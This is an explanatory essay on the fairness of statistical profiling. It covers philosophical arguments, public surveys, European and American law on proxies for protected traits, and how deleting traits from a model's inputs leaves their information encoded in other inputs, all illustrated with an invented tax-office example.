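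Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the duty to treat people as individuals on respect for their autonomy. The duty requires a decision-maker to give due weight to the choices by which people have shaped their own lives, but it does not forbid generalising from statistics. An inspector who suspects a woman because of her birthplace and never looks at her twenty years of accurate tax returns fails to respect her as an individual. If he considers the returns properly and also gives her birthplace a little weight, he may have fully met the duty.

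This argument comes closer than the others here to justifying the word "solely". It implies that judging someone only by a trait is wrong when evidence of their choices is available, and that giving this evidence only token weight is wrong too. It doesn't show that a trait must never be the deciding factor. It also requires, rather than merely permits, officials to consider past conduct, including whatever someone has done since an old conviction.

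Social convention could justify a stricter rule for race. Eidelson distinguishes disrespect that depends on convention, such as a raised middle finger, from disrespect that doesn't. In a country with a history of racial oppression, giving race any weight may convey contempt even when the official feels none, whereas the same inference from left-handedness would not.

Philosophers dispute whether disrespect is what makes discrimination wrong. Thomsen sets out another of Lippert-Rasmussen's objections, that disrespectful discrimination seems no worse than respectful discrimination. A taxpayer whom the office investigates because of her birthplace loses the same time and sleep whatever the official thought of her. On a rival view that Thomsen considers, disrespect is evidence about the character and blameworthiness of the person who discriminates. That would make it an odd test for a statistical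 model, which has no attitude to anyone, although the people who chose its inputs do have attitudes.

### The capacity to choose otherwise

Wasserman (1991) and Pundik (2017), cited by Di Bello and colleagues, argue that profiling undermines the recognition of defendants as autonomous agents. A court that convicts a man of fraud treats the fraud as his free choice, but if it infers his guilt from his birthplace, it treats the fraud as a product of his origins. The court can't consistently do both, so it must not use birthplace to convict him.

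A choice can be predictable and still be free. If a woman's friends are sure she will return a lost wallet, she still deserves credit for returning it. A statistic about a group implies even less about any member's freedom. In group B, 96% of taxpayers are honest, so nobody could reasonably conclude from the fraud rate that being born there forces people to cheat.

This reply does not refute a weaker version of the argument. Even if prediction and freedom are compatible, a state that acts on predictions gives people less opportunity to prove those predictions wrong. In a passage that Monahan quotes, Underwood writes that prediction conflicts most with autonomy when the predicted behaviour is under the person's direct control. This would explain why it seems worse to detain someone for a predicted burglary than to quarantine someone for a predicted infection.

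Under the original argument, a court may not give a trait any weight in a verdict of guilt, because the alleged contradiction arises however small the weight is. The argument barely affects the tax office, since opening an investigation doesn't require deciding whether the taxpayer cheated. Unlike the argument from control, it also applies to past conduct, because a court that infers a new burglary from an old one also seems to assume that the defendant could not change. As Di Bello and colleagues point out, American courts already share some of this concern and generally don't admit evidence of earlier similar crimes to prove that a defendant committed the present one.

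### Who bears the risk of error

Some innocent people will face suspicion under any method, so it matters how that risk is spread. Di Bello and O'Neil argued in 2020 that profile evidence is unfair to innocent people who fit the profile, because it exposes them to a higher risk of false conviction than other innocent people.

The same reasoning applies to investigations. Under the tax office's lottery, an honest person in either group has about a 1.7% chance of being investigated. If the office investigates only group B, that chance rises to 3% for honest people in group B and falls to zero for those in group A. Everyone benefits from the policy, but the only honest people who risk being investigated are those in group B.

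Yet any useful evidence concentrates risk on the innocent people who match it. Using a mismatch, for example, places all the risk on the 3% of honest taxpayers who have one. The best answer is that the mistakes behind a mismatch affect different people from year to year, whereas a birthplace never changes. If mistakes occur independently each year, about 26% of honest people in group B will be investigated at least once in ten years, compared with none in group A. If other agencies also use birthplace, the same people bear the risk of those agencies' mistakes too.

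The argument is harder to sustain when the office has enough staff to investigate everyone above its threshold. Honest people in group B then face a 3% risk whether or not the office uses birthplace, and using it only spares the 147 honest people in group A who have a mismatch. Ignoring birthplace would make the risks equal, but only by raising the risk in group A. The office might still prefer to ignore birthplace because doing so would uncover 60 more frauds, but that reason doesn't concern fairness to group B.

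This argument supports a decisive-factor rule, because birthplace shifts no risk if it never changes whom the office investigates. The argument does not automatically exempt past conduct, since a former offender who now obeys the law also faces more suspicion than other honest people. Treating him differently from someone born in region B requires the further claim that he could have avoided his record, which brings back the argument from control.

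### Moral limits on belief

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In a much-discussed kind of example, most of the Black people at a club are staff, and a guest assumes that a Black member is a waiter. The guest's evidence is fairly good, but the member has good reason to object to the assumption itself, as well as to any order for drinks.

Renée Bolinger, another philosopher, focuses on accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled. The evidence needed to accept a claim depends partly on what happens if it is false. When people accept claims about someone because of that person's race, their mistakes are harmful, and many people make the same mistake about the same person. So statistics about a racial group may not be enough to accept a claim about one of its members, even if they make the claim highly probable.

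Critics reply that moral harms are reasons to act differently, not evidence that a claim is false. The guest can greet everyone politely while still acknowledging who usually works at the club. Bolinger's version partly avoids this reply because it lets the guest keep an accurate estimate of the probability.

For the same reason, her argument does not forbid the tax office to calculate that someone has a 45% probability of fraud, but it does forbid an inspector to treat that person as a cheat. The office could respect this by sending a letter that asks the person to explain the two income figures, without making an accusation.

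The argument applies most clearly when a trait is the sole basis for accepting a claim. It might also apply when a trait makes otherwise insufficient evidence sufficient, but it gives no reason to exclude a trait that doesn't affect whether the evidence is sufficient. A criminal record can lead to the same repeated mistakes about someone who has reformed, so the argument exempts past conduct only if those mistakes matter less.

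### Compounding past injustice

Some traits predict behaviour because of wrongs the person has suffered. Monahan reports that patients in the MacArthur study who had suffered serious abuse as children were 51% more likely to commit a violent act after leaving hospital. If a judge lengthened a man's sentence because his father had beaten him, the man would suffer a second time because of what his father did.

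The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice. If someone has suffered an injustice, others have a reason not to use its effects as grounds for making that person still worse off. This duty protects some traits and not others. Suppose people in region B hide their income because the state long excluded them from regular jobs. Using their birthplace against them would then compound an injustice. If they cheat more because many of them are rich and have clever accountants, they can't object on this ground.

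But the judge's restraint may harm someone else. A man who is dangerous because he was abused as a child is still dangerous, and his next victim had no part in that abuse. Hellman's duty is one reason among several, so a judge could accept it and still decide that public safety outweighs it. The duty has more force in the tax office, where ignoring birthplace leaves 19 more frauds undetected but puts nobody in physical danger.

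Since the wrong is making a victim worse off, this argument condemns using a trait whenever it changes the result, even alongside other grounds. The argument also applies to much besides traits. In a study that Monahan cites, 42% of people with court records of childhood abuse or neglect were arrested as adults, compared with 33% of a comparison group. Their arrest records therefore partly reflect what other people did to them. Even the income mismatch could compound an injustice, if discrimination had pushed one group into trades where employers keep careless records. On its own, Hellman's argument gives no general reason to prefer facts about conduct.

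### What people consider fair

For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people in the United States about a program that helps judges decide on bail. They asked about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, the risk-scoring program in the *Loomis* case. The figures below come from 196 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

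| Information about the defendant | Share who considered it fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

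These workers were whiter, more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole. The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the population, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with one another less.

The ranking only partly follows the distinction between conduct and traits. Behaviour at school is conduct, yet it ranked last, below neighbourhood safety. Current charges ranked first, although they are accusations that no court has yet tested. Many respondents may have cared more about how closely the information related to crime than about whether it recorded conduct.

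The reasons people gave fit that reading. In a pilot survey, respondents could choose from eight reasons, including whether the information was relevant, reliable or private, whether a person could change it by choice, and whether it might harm a protected group. They cited relevance in 74% of their answers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used people's ratings of an input on these eight points to predict whether those people would call it fair, and were right in about 88% of cases. The two points about discrimination added nothing statistically significant to the prediction. But none of the ten inputs was race, sex or age, so the survey can't show how people would judge those.

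Scurich and Monahan (2016), in *Evidence-based sentencing*, asked about all three. Evidence-based sentencing means basing sentences partly on the statistical risk that offenders will commit another crime. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, points out that the "evidence" is research on what predicts reoffending, not evidence from the particular case.

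More than 600 people, weighted to represent the US population, said whether they would support shorter sentences for older, female or white offenders, all else being equal. More than three-quarters opposed using race, but almost half were open to using sex and more than three-quarters to using age. People can't control their age or their race, so lack of control can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that everyone who lives long enough is young and then old, so a rule based on age treats people more equally over a lifetime. The wording may also matter, because "shorter sentences for older offenders" sounds merciful even though it also means longer sentences for younger ones.

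More recent research has concentrated on who should decide. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Each considered one of four decisions: a health insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage. Participants preferred human to automated decisions in three of the four scenarios, partly because they thought a person could understand context and consider things not captured in numbers. The survey did not cover which facts about a person are fair to use, so someone who prefers a human decision-maker might still want that person to consider age.

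Lawmakers can use surveys like these to gauge whether the public is likely to regard a rule as legitimate. Surveys can also refute a claim that everyone finds some practice repugnant. But they can't settle whether the practice is right, since majorities have supported racial discrimination, and the people a rule burdens may be too few to affect the result.

Some disagreements about fairness may be disagreements about facts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that respondents reasoned similarly once they had judged an input's properties, but they often disagreed about causes, such as whether a bad neighbourhood leads people to break their bail conditions. Better data could resolve some of those disputes. Respondents agreed least about whether an input results from membership of a protected group or harms such a group.

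## When does one fact count as a proxy for a protected trait?

If a law barred the invented tax office from using only birthplace in its decisions, the office could easily get round it by using each taxpayer's telephone dialling code or home district to select many of the same people. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which other facts to treat as if they were the trait. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing answers into three families, which define a proxy by statistics, by the history behind a correlation, or by what the decision-maker intended.

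Hellman tests these definitions on two cases. In the first, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information, but an insurer's algorithm considers whether an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the second, a bank's algorithm relies on zip codes and, without any data on race, turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Hellman calls this "unintentional redlining", after the American practice of refusing to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. The case resembles Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of the bank and its postcodes.

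Both facts look like proxies, yet most definitions capture only one of them or neither.

| A fact is a proxy if | Facebook group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the trait | Proxy | Proxy |
| It predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Past discrimination explains the correlation | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |
| Someone chose it in order to select by the trait | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

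### Statistical definitions

Counting every correlated fact as a proxy gives the right answer in both cases but covers far too many facts. In the tax office, 5.3% of group B have an income mismatch, compared with 4.1% of group A, only because more of them commit fraud. The mismatch therefore correlates with birthplace, and a rule against using correlated facts would stop the office from looking at undeclared income.

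Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why the fact is useful to the decision-maker. In their original version of the insurance case, the Facebook group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are strongly linked to certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to come from families with such a variant, so membership predicts insurance claims. But membership would probably predict nothing among people with the same genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information.

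The same fact can be a proxy for one trait and not for another. Membership in this group also correlates with race, but it would probably still predict claims among people of the same race. Prince and Schwarcz therefore conclude that it is not a proxy for race, even if African Americans end up paying more.

The tax office can make the same comparison. Suppose the law forbids it from using region of birth. 90% of group B and 10% of group A have phone numbers with region B's dialling code, whether or not they commit fraud. 3,000 members of group B and 1,250 of group A live in a district where fraud is more common in both groups.

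| Share who committed fraud | With the code | Without the code | In the district | Outside the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Group B | 4% | 4% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Everyone | 3.8% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The code predicts fraud among all taxpayers but not within either group, so it is useful only because it reveals birthplace. Living in the district is associated with 2.3 times the fraud rate overall and twice the rate within each group, so most of its predictive power does not depend on birthplace. The mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 20 in both groups, so it is clearly not a proxy by this test.

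Hellman objects that the zip codes in the redlining case resemble the district. They correlate with wealth and income as well as race, so they would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. As she reads Prince and Schwarcz, a fact is a proxy only if all its predictive power comes from the trait, so the bank's zip codes would not count. That test would have the same weakness as a sole-basis rule, because a bank could defend almost any input by showing that it was also useful for another reason.

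But Prince and Schwarcz's own definition is wider than that. It requires the usefulness of the practice to derive "at least in part" from its unequal effect, so a zip code could qualify if race helped to predict repayment in ways that the bank's other data did not capture more directly. This wording sets no lower limit. A small part of the district's predictive power comes from birthplace, but the tax office can't tell from the definition whether that is enough to make the district a proxy.

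### History and intention

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson thinks it is a mistake to focus on correlation. On her account, as Hellman describes it, a fact is a proxy if discrimination against a group began a chain of causes that explains why using the fact picks out the people it does. The fact need not correlate with the trait today. Zip codes are proxies wherever past discrimination helped determine who lives where.

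The Facebook group probably doesn't count as a proxy under a definition based on past discrimination, because patients and their families might want to share their experiences even in a society that had never mistreated people with inherited diseases. The dialling code doesn't count either if people have it simply because they bought their first telephone in region B, even though it is useful to the tax office only as evidence of birthplace. The definition can also cover too much. It would include some income mismatches if past discrimination explains why members of group B work for careless employers.

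The test in American constitutional law is intent. Massachusetts used to give veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

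By that standard, learned models almost never use proxies. Nobody at the insurer or the bank set out to select by genes or race. Even a bank that discovered its model was using zip codes as a stand-in for race could keep using them, as long as it wanted the accuracy and merely tolerated the racial effect.

### Treating the fact as if it were the trait

Hellman accepts all three families as descriptions of how people use the word "proxy." She argues that the useful question is whether the law should treat a fact as if it were the trait. The answer depends on the context. In a club that allows proxy voting, one member becomes another's proxy because the absent member appoints her, whether or not the two usually agree. That rule makes sense because of the purpose of voting. A definition of proxies for discrimination law likewise needs an account of what discrimination is and why the law protects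 some traits.

People disagree about whether a fact must be chosen deliberately to count as a proxy. Hellman imagines a manager, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black applicant lower because of it. If discrimination means treating someone worse for a reason one accepts, Jack has not discriminated by race, and only deliberately chosen proxies count. Hellman instead holds that it is enough for race to have caused the worse treatment. On that view, Jack has discriminated, and a model can use a proxy without anyone intending it.

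She believes the law protects race and sex because treating people worse on those grounds is especially likely to express contempt for them. In her view, a fact is therefore a proxy if using it expresses much the same thing. For example, a hiring system might mark down graduates of Wellesley, an American women's college. She counts attendance there as a proxy for sex because excluding its graduates conveys nearly the same message as excluding women. She finds zip code a less clear case, but plausibly a proxy, because people associate refusing loans by neighbourhood with race.

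This approach explains why the examples suggest different answers. But a model might identify people's race from a combination of inputs that means nothing to anyone who looks at it. If the combination expresses nothing, it is apparently not a proxy in Hellman's sense, however accurately it identifies race. *Learning to Discriminate*, which discusses tools that predict reoffending, argues that a perfect proxy for race would be worse than an imperfect one on some accounts of why discrimination is wrong.

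Hellman does not apply her view to the Facebook group, and it is hard to see what charging its members more would express. Another reason for protecting genetic information fits this case better. Prince and Schwarcz point out that some anti-discrimination rules exist to avoid deterring people from doing something valuable. If joining a patients' group could raise someone's premium, some patients would stay away, just as fear of higher premiums might keep them from taking a genetic test.

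### "Inextricably linked" criteria in European law

European courts treat the use of a criterion as direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, whatever the decision-maker intended. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) trace this idea through the case law and ask how it would apply to algorithms.

In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a decision based on pregnancy discriminates by sex, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. Under the court's reasoning in *Maruko* (2008), a credit-scoring model that rewarded marriage would discriminate directly against gay people in a country where same-sex couples could not marry.

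British judges treat a criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic only if there is an "exact correspondence" between the people it disadvantages and the people with the characteristic. Their standard example is *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 62 therefore had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. Most men were unaffected, but everyone who lost out because of the difference was a man.

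The CJEU takes a looser approach, under which the fact need not correspond exactly to the protected trait. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer who bans all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief does not discriminate directly, since anyone may hold a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs can be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect an employee wearing a large political badge.

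Weerts and colleagues find that the cases share one question, which is whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the characteristic. The man of 62 would have reached pension age if he had been a woman, and a Muslim woman would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. They infer that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the characteristic, while a statistical link can be enough for indirect discrimination, though they acknowledge that no court has expressly said so.

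Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, cites scholars who point out that the CJEU has never settled whether an overlap of nearly 100% is necessary or whether 90% or 80% would be enough. If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the dialling code would be an unsettled case, because 90% of the people who have it belong to group B. A British court would probably not consider the link inextricable, because 500 members of group A also have the code.

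### Capacity and use

A claimant must show both that the fact has the right kind of link to the trait and that it influenced the result. Weerts and colleagues adopt a distinction from Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the trait from the fact, and proxy use is the extent to which the fact influences the result. For example, software can probably infer skin colour from photographs of faces, but a program that processes such photographs does not necessarily use that information against anyone.

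High capacity does not by itself establish an inextricable link. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with American census data on 48,842 people. All but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands are men, and all 23 people whose native country is Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. The first fact appears to reveal sex, and the second race. "Husband" is a gendered word, so a man recorded as one would have been recorded differently if he were a woman. The figure for Laos, however, rests on very few people, and a country can have more than one ethnic group.

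A simple proxy is a single fact that reveals a protected trait, as being a husband reveals sex. A complex proxy is a set of facts that reveal the trait only in combination. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over 50 reveals much about a person's sex, but if everyone over 50 who attended did so before the change, the two facts together identify men. Learned models can combine many more facts, and Weerts and colleagues consider it uncertain how complex a proxy the courts would accept.

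An auditor can test whether a program uses a proxy the same way they would test whether it uses birthplace itself, by changing the input and rerunning the program. In the tax office, a taxpayer with a mismatch has a 44% probability of fraud with region B's dialling code and 31% without it, so at the 35% threshold the code determines whether the office investigates them. Testing a complex proxy is harder because the auditor first has to know which combination of inputs to change.

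According to Weerts and colleagues, a proxy need not be the only or even the main cause of worse treatment, but it must have had a significant influence. It must also be a reason for the treatment and not just part of the background. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim of direct sex discrimination because the reason for the dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship.

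### Birthplace and ethnic origin

The CJEU does not treat country of birth alone as a proxy for ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), it held that a person's country of birth cannot establish a direct or inextricable link with a particular ethnic origin, partly because a country may contain several ethnic groups.

The Court returned to the question in December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing. Denmark requires some poor neighbourhoods to reduce their share of public family housing, and tenants can lose their homes as a result. The requirement applies only if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Similarly poor neighbourhoods with fewer such residents are exempt.

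The CJEU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment, repeats that neither nationality nor country of birth is sufficient by itself. But a criterion can be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups, and a law's preparatory documents can help show the link. The Danish criterion combines a person's birthplace, their parents' birthplace and nationality, and Denmark's classification of countries as Western or non-Western. The Court left the final decision to the Danish court, but *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (de Vries and Ganty, 2026) argues that the Court's guidance leaves very little room for any answer except direct discrimination.

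The judgment is also in tension with the British requirement of exact correspondence. Some tenants in the affected neighbourhoods have no immigrant background but run the same risk of losing their homes. De Vries and Ganty explain that this does not prevent a finding of direct discrimination. The CJEU had already held in *CHEZ* (2015) that a measure based on ethnic origin can discriminate directly even if some of the people it harms do not belong to the targeted group.

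The insistence on several factors means that the tax office might avoid a finding of direct ethnic discrimination if it selected taxpayers by region of birth alone. Strangely, its legal position would be weaker if it also considered their parents' birthplace and nationality, because it would then come closer to the Danish criterion. De Vries and Ganty object that real discrimination often depends on a single feature, such as a surname or skin colour, which people treat as a sign of ethnicity. They warn that governments could exploit the gap by designing measures around one formally unprotected criterion.

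### Why it matters whether discrimination is direct

Whether a court treats the use of a proxy as direct or indirect discrimination can decide the case, because in EU law a decision-maker can usually justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination. If the discrimination is direct, the proxy's accuracy is no defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims.

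According to Kelly-Lyth, an employer who deducts five points from every applicant who attended a girls' school is liable for direct discrimination, regardless of the scorer's state of mind. She argues that the same must hold if an algorithm deducts the points. The ban on direct discrimination has narrow exceptions, such as genuine job requirements, and the rules on age are more permissive.

Kelly-Lyth's example of a hiring model that favours slow speech and active verbs is harder to classify. If women tend to speak faster and more tentatively, the model puts them at a disadvantage. If this is treated as indirect discrimination, the employer may try to justify it by showing that the favoured traits predict good work. But if the model learned to favour those traits from recruiters who were biased towards men, Kelly-Lyth thinks it may be reproducing their direct discrimination. The employer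 could not then justify it, even though the inputs and scores would be the same.

The tax office faces the same alternatives if groups A and B are ethnic groups. Suppose it investigates everyone who has both a mismatch and region B's dialling code. It will find about 114 frauds in 258 investigations, compared with 99 if it chose 258 people with a mismatch at random. If the code is inextricably linked to ethnic origin, the 15 extra frauds don't help the office in court. If the link is weaker, the office can argue that the extra frauds justify the practice. It would still have to explain why about 130 of the 144 honest people it investigates should come from group B, and why no less discriminatory method would work as well.

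Claimants may still prefer to allege indirect discrimination, because they do not have to identify the proxy. Weerts and colleagues note that looking at effects avoids difficult questions about how a model works. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm had discriminated against women when showing job advertisements. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reports that women made up 85–97% of the users shown advertisements for secretaries, while men made up 96% of those shown advertisements for mechanics. Such figures show a disadvantage even if nobody knows which user data produced it.

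### Competing American rules

US courts have no single test for a proxy, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* shows by comparing their decisions on race. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), a case about voting rights for people of Hawaiian ancestry, the Supreme Court called ancestry a proxy for race even though the two did not fully overlap. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to treat an employer's ban on locks, the hairstyle a Black applicant wore, as a proxy for racial discrimination, even though the hairstyle is closely associated with race.

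The appeals court in *Williams v. Dart* (2020) treated possible proxies for race inconsistently even within one judgment. A sheriff in Chicago had kept more than 80 people in jail after judges granted them bail, and four in five of them were Black. The court accepted that two of the factors he considered, neighbourhood and arrest history, were plausible proxies for race, citing the city's segregation and allegations that police disproportionately arrested African Americans. It hesitated over a third factor, the pending charge, because nobody had explained how it worked as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that racial disparities in charging are also well documented.

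The federal government now applies a version of the intentional definition. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance for organisations that receive federal funds. Under the guidance, in a passage Hellman quotes, neutral criteria that function as proxies are unlawful if someone designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. Its examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting.

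*Feeney* made intention necessary, but whether it is also sufficient is disputed. The memorandum treats intention as sufficient, which matters most for efforts to increase diversity. Suppose a university favours applicants who would be the first college graduates in their families because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. This preference would violate the memorandum's passage, but unintentional redlining by a bank would not. Hellman reaches nearly the opposite conclusions. She does not consider the university's criterion a proxy for race, because using it is much less likely than using race to express contempt for anyone.

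California and Illinois restrict the use of proxies in employment without clearly requiring intent. California's regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. They forbid employers to use a proxy that discriminates, subject to the usual defences. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers that use artificial intelligence to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Naming one input makes the Illinois rule easier to apply, but courts may have to decide how to treat other geographical data, and "use as a proxy" could still mean deliberate use.

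A fact can openly reveal a protected trait and also record what someone did, as some university admissions essays do. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred universities from favouring applicants because of their race but allowed them to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected her life. If she overcame racial discrimination, a university may reward the courage and determination she showed, but not her race. It also may not use essays to bring back the racial preferences that the Court had forbidden.

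An essay of this kind has almost perfect proxy capacity, so the Court's distinction must depend on how the university uses it. Hellman sees a puzzle in determining when an admissions decision that relies on the essay is based on race in the forbidden sense. The but-for question helps little, since an applicant of another race might never have faced the discrimination and would then have had nothing similar to write about. A more useful question is whether the university gives the same credit to applicants who showed as much determination in overcoming poverty or illness. If it does, it is rewarding what applicants did. But under the 2025 memorandum, a university could still face legal trouble for asking about "lived experience" if its purpose was to admit more students of a particular race.

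## What happens when traits and obvious proxies are removed from a model's inputs?

A tax office that wants to avoid using birthplace or a proxy for it might delete region of birth and telephone dialling code from its data and train its model on the remaining columns. But if fraud rates differ between regions, any input that partly reveals a person's region will help reduce errors, so training will give it some weight.

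Suppose the office keeps postcodes, and 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in one of them. Within each group, people in that postcode are no more likely than others to commit fraud or to have an income mismatch. The proportions are the same as for the dialling code, so deleting the dialling code makes no difference. The results for taxpayers with a mismatch are as follows.

| Taxpayers with a mismatch | Committed fraud | Honest | Probability of fraud | Share from group B |
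|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the postcode | 114 | 144 | 44.1% | 92% |
| Elsewhere | 66 | 147 | 31.0% | 12% |

The office's threshold of 35% falls between the two probabilities, so the office investigates the about 258 people who have a mismatch and live in the postcode, 92% of whom are from group B. When the model used region of birth, the office investigated 264 people, all from group B, and it still investigates about 238 of them.

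Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Other data contain information about the trait, so deleting the trait doesn't delete the information.

Deleting birthplace hardly changes the list's composition, but it does replace some of the people on it. About 26 members of group B escape investigation because they live outside the postcode, and about 21 members of group A are added because they live in it. Those 21 have a 29% probability of fraud, like everyone else in group A with a mismatch. Without birthplace, the model overestimates this at 44% because most of their neighbours come from group B.

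If the office deleted the postcode as well, the model would have only the mismatch left, and the office would investigate all 471 people who have one. Deletion works in this example because there are so few columns, but a real tax authority may have hundreds.

### Where the deleted weight goes

In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, a formula gives the amount of weight that moves from a deleted trait to another input. Economists call the effect omitted-variable bias. For the postcode, the formula is:

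γ = β₂ + β₃ × α

Here γ is the weight of the postcode after the office deletes region of birth, and β₂ is the weight it would have if region of birth were still in the model. β₃ is the weight of region of birth, and α is the difference between group B's share inside the postcode and its share outside.

Among people with a mismatch, β₂ is zero because the postcode predicts nothing within either group. β₃ is 16.5 percentage points, the difference between group B's 45.5% probability of fraud and group A's 29.0%. α is 92.0% minus 12.4%, or 0.796. The postcode's new weight is therefore:

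0 + 16.5 × 0.796 ≈ 13.1 percentage points

This is the gap between 44.1% and 31.0%. The postcode has taken over about 80% of the weight of birthplace.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, illustrate the formula with 50 Black defendants, 80% of whom have a criminal record, and 50 white defendants, 30% of whom do. In a model that includes race, a record raises the predicted probability of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points, and being Black raises it by 33.0. Without race, a record raises it by 70.7 points. The additional 16.6 points come from race, and the model also adds them for white defendants with a record.

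The formula holds whether or not any of the inputs causes the outcome. None of the trait's weight shifts to the remaining input if the trait adds no predictive power beyond the other inputs (β₃ is zero) or if the remaining input is unrelated to the trait (α is zero).

The income mismatch also picks up a little of the deleted weight. Group B makes up 56% of taxpayers with a mismatch and 50% of the rest. In a linear model with only these two inputs, deleting region of birth adds about 0.1 percentage points to the mismatch's weight of nearly 37. A fact that is strongly linked to the fraud and only weakly linked to birthplace remains almost entirely evidence of fraud.

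### How much the remaining inputs reveal

Datasets vary greatly in how much information about a trait remains after deletion. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to guess a trait from all the other inputs in datasets common in fairness research. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The invented postcode alone would score 0.90.

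| What researchers use the data to predict | Trait | Score for guessing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Violent crime rate | Ethnicity | 0.98 |
| Income above $50,000 | Gender | 0.93 |
| Credit risk | Age (25 or under) | 0.79 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Ethnicity | 0.69 |
| Employment | Ethnicity | 0.68 |

The income data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so the high score for gender is unsurprising. Ethnicity is much harder to guess from the COMPAS data, so deleting it removes more of the information.

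Ceccon and colleagues then tested how models use this information when their training data is biased. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones and withheld the trait itself from the models. They then measured how often each group's deserving members got a favourable prediction. In the income data, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points with the original labels, 21 points with a fifth of women's favourable labels changed, and 55 points with all of them changed. In the COMPAS and employment data, where ethnicity is hard to guess, even changing all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels did not significantly widen the gap between groups.

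A model can thus learn a bias against a group only to the extent that its inputs indicate who belongs to that group. If inspectors had overlooked much of the fraud in group A, a tax model that used postcodes could learn to miss it too.

Deleting proxies can reduce this effect. Ceccon and colleagues removed the input most correlated with the trait, retrained the models and repeated this until the remaining inputs revealed nothing about the trait. The biased labels did less damage as the inputs became less revealing. However, this approach may require deleting many inputs besides the obvious proxies, and some of them may have legitimate uses.

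### Inputs that reveal a trait only in combination

Suppose the tax office deletes the postcode but keeps nine facts about each taxpayer, such as whether they use a particular bank or broadband provider. Each fact is true of 70% of group B and 30% of group A. Within each group, the facts are unrelated to one another, to fraud and to mismatches.

None of these nine facts looks much like a proxy for birthplace. A guess at a taxpayer's group based on just one of them would be right 70% of the time. Guessing group B whenever at least five of the nine were true would be right 90% of the time, as often as guessing from the postcode. If the model learned the probabilities accurately, the office would again investigate about 258 people, 92% of them from group B.

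An auditor who wants to find such a combination has to look inside the model. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson's *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* presents algorithms that search a linear model for a part of its calculation that correlates closely with a protected attribute and influences the result. In the tax model, the sum of the nine weighted facts would be such a part.

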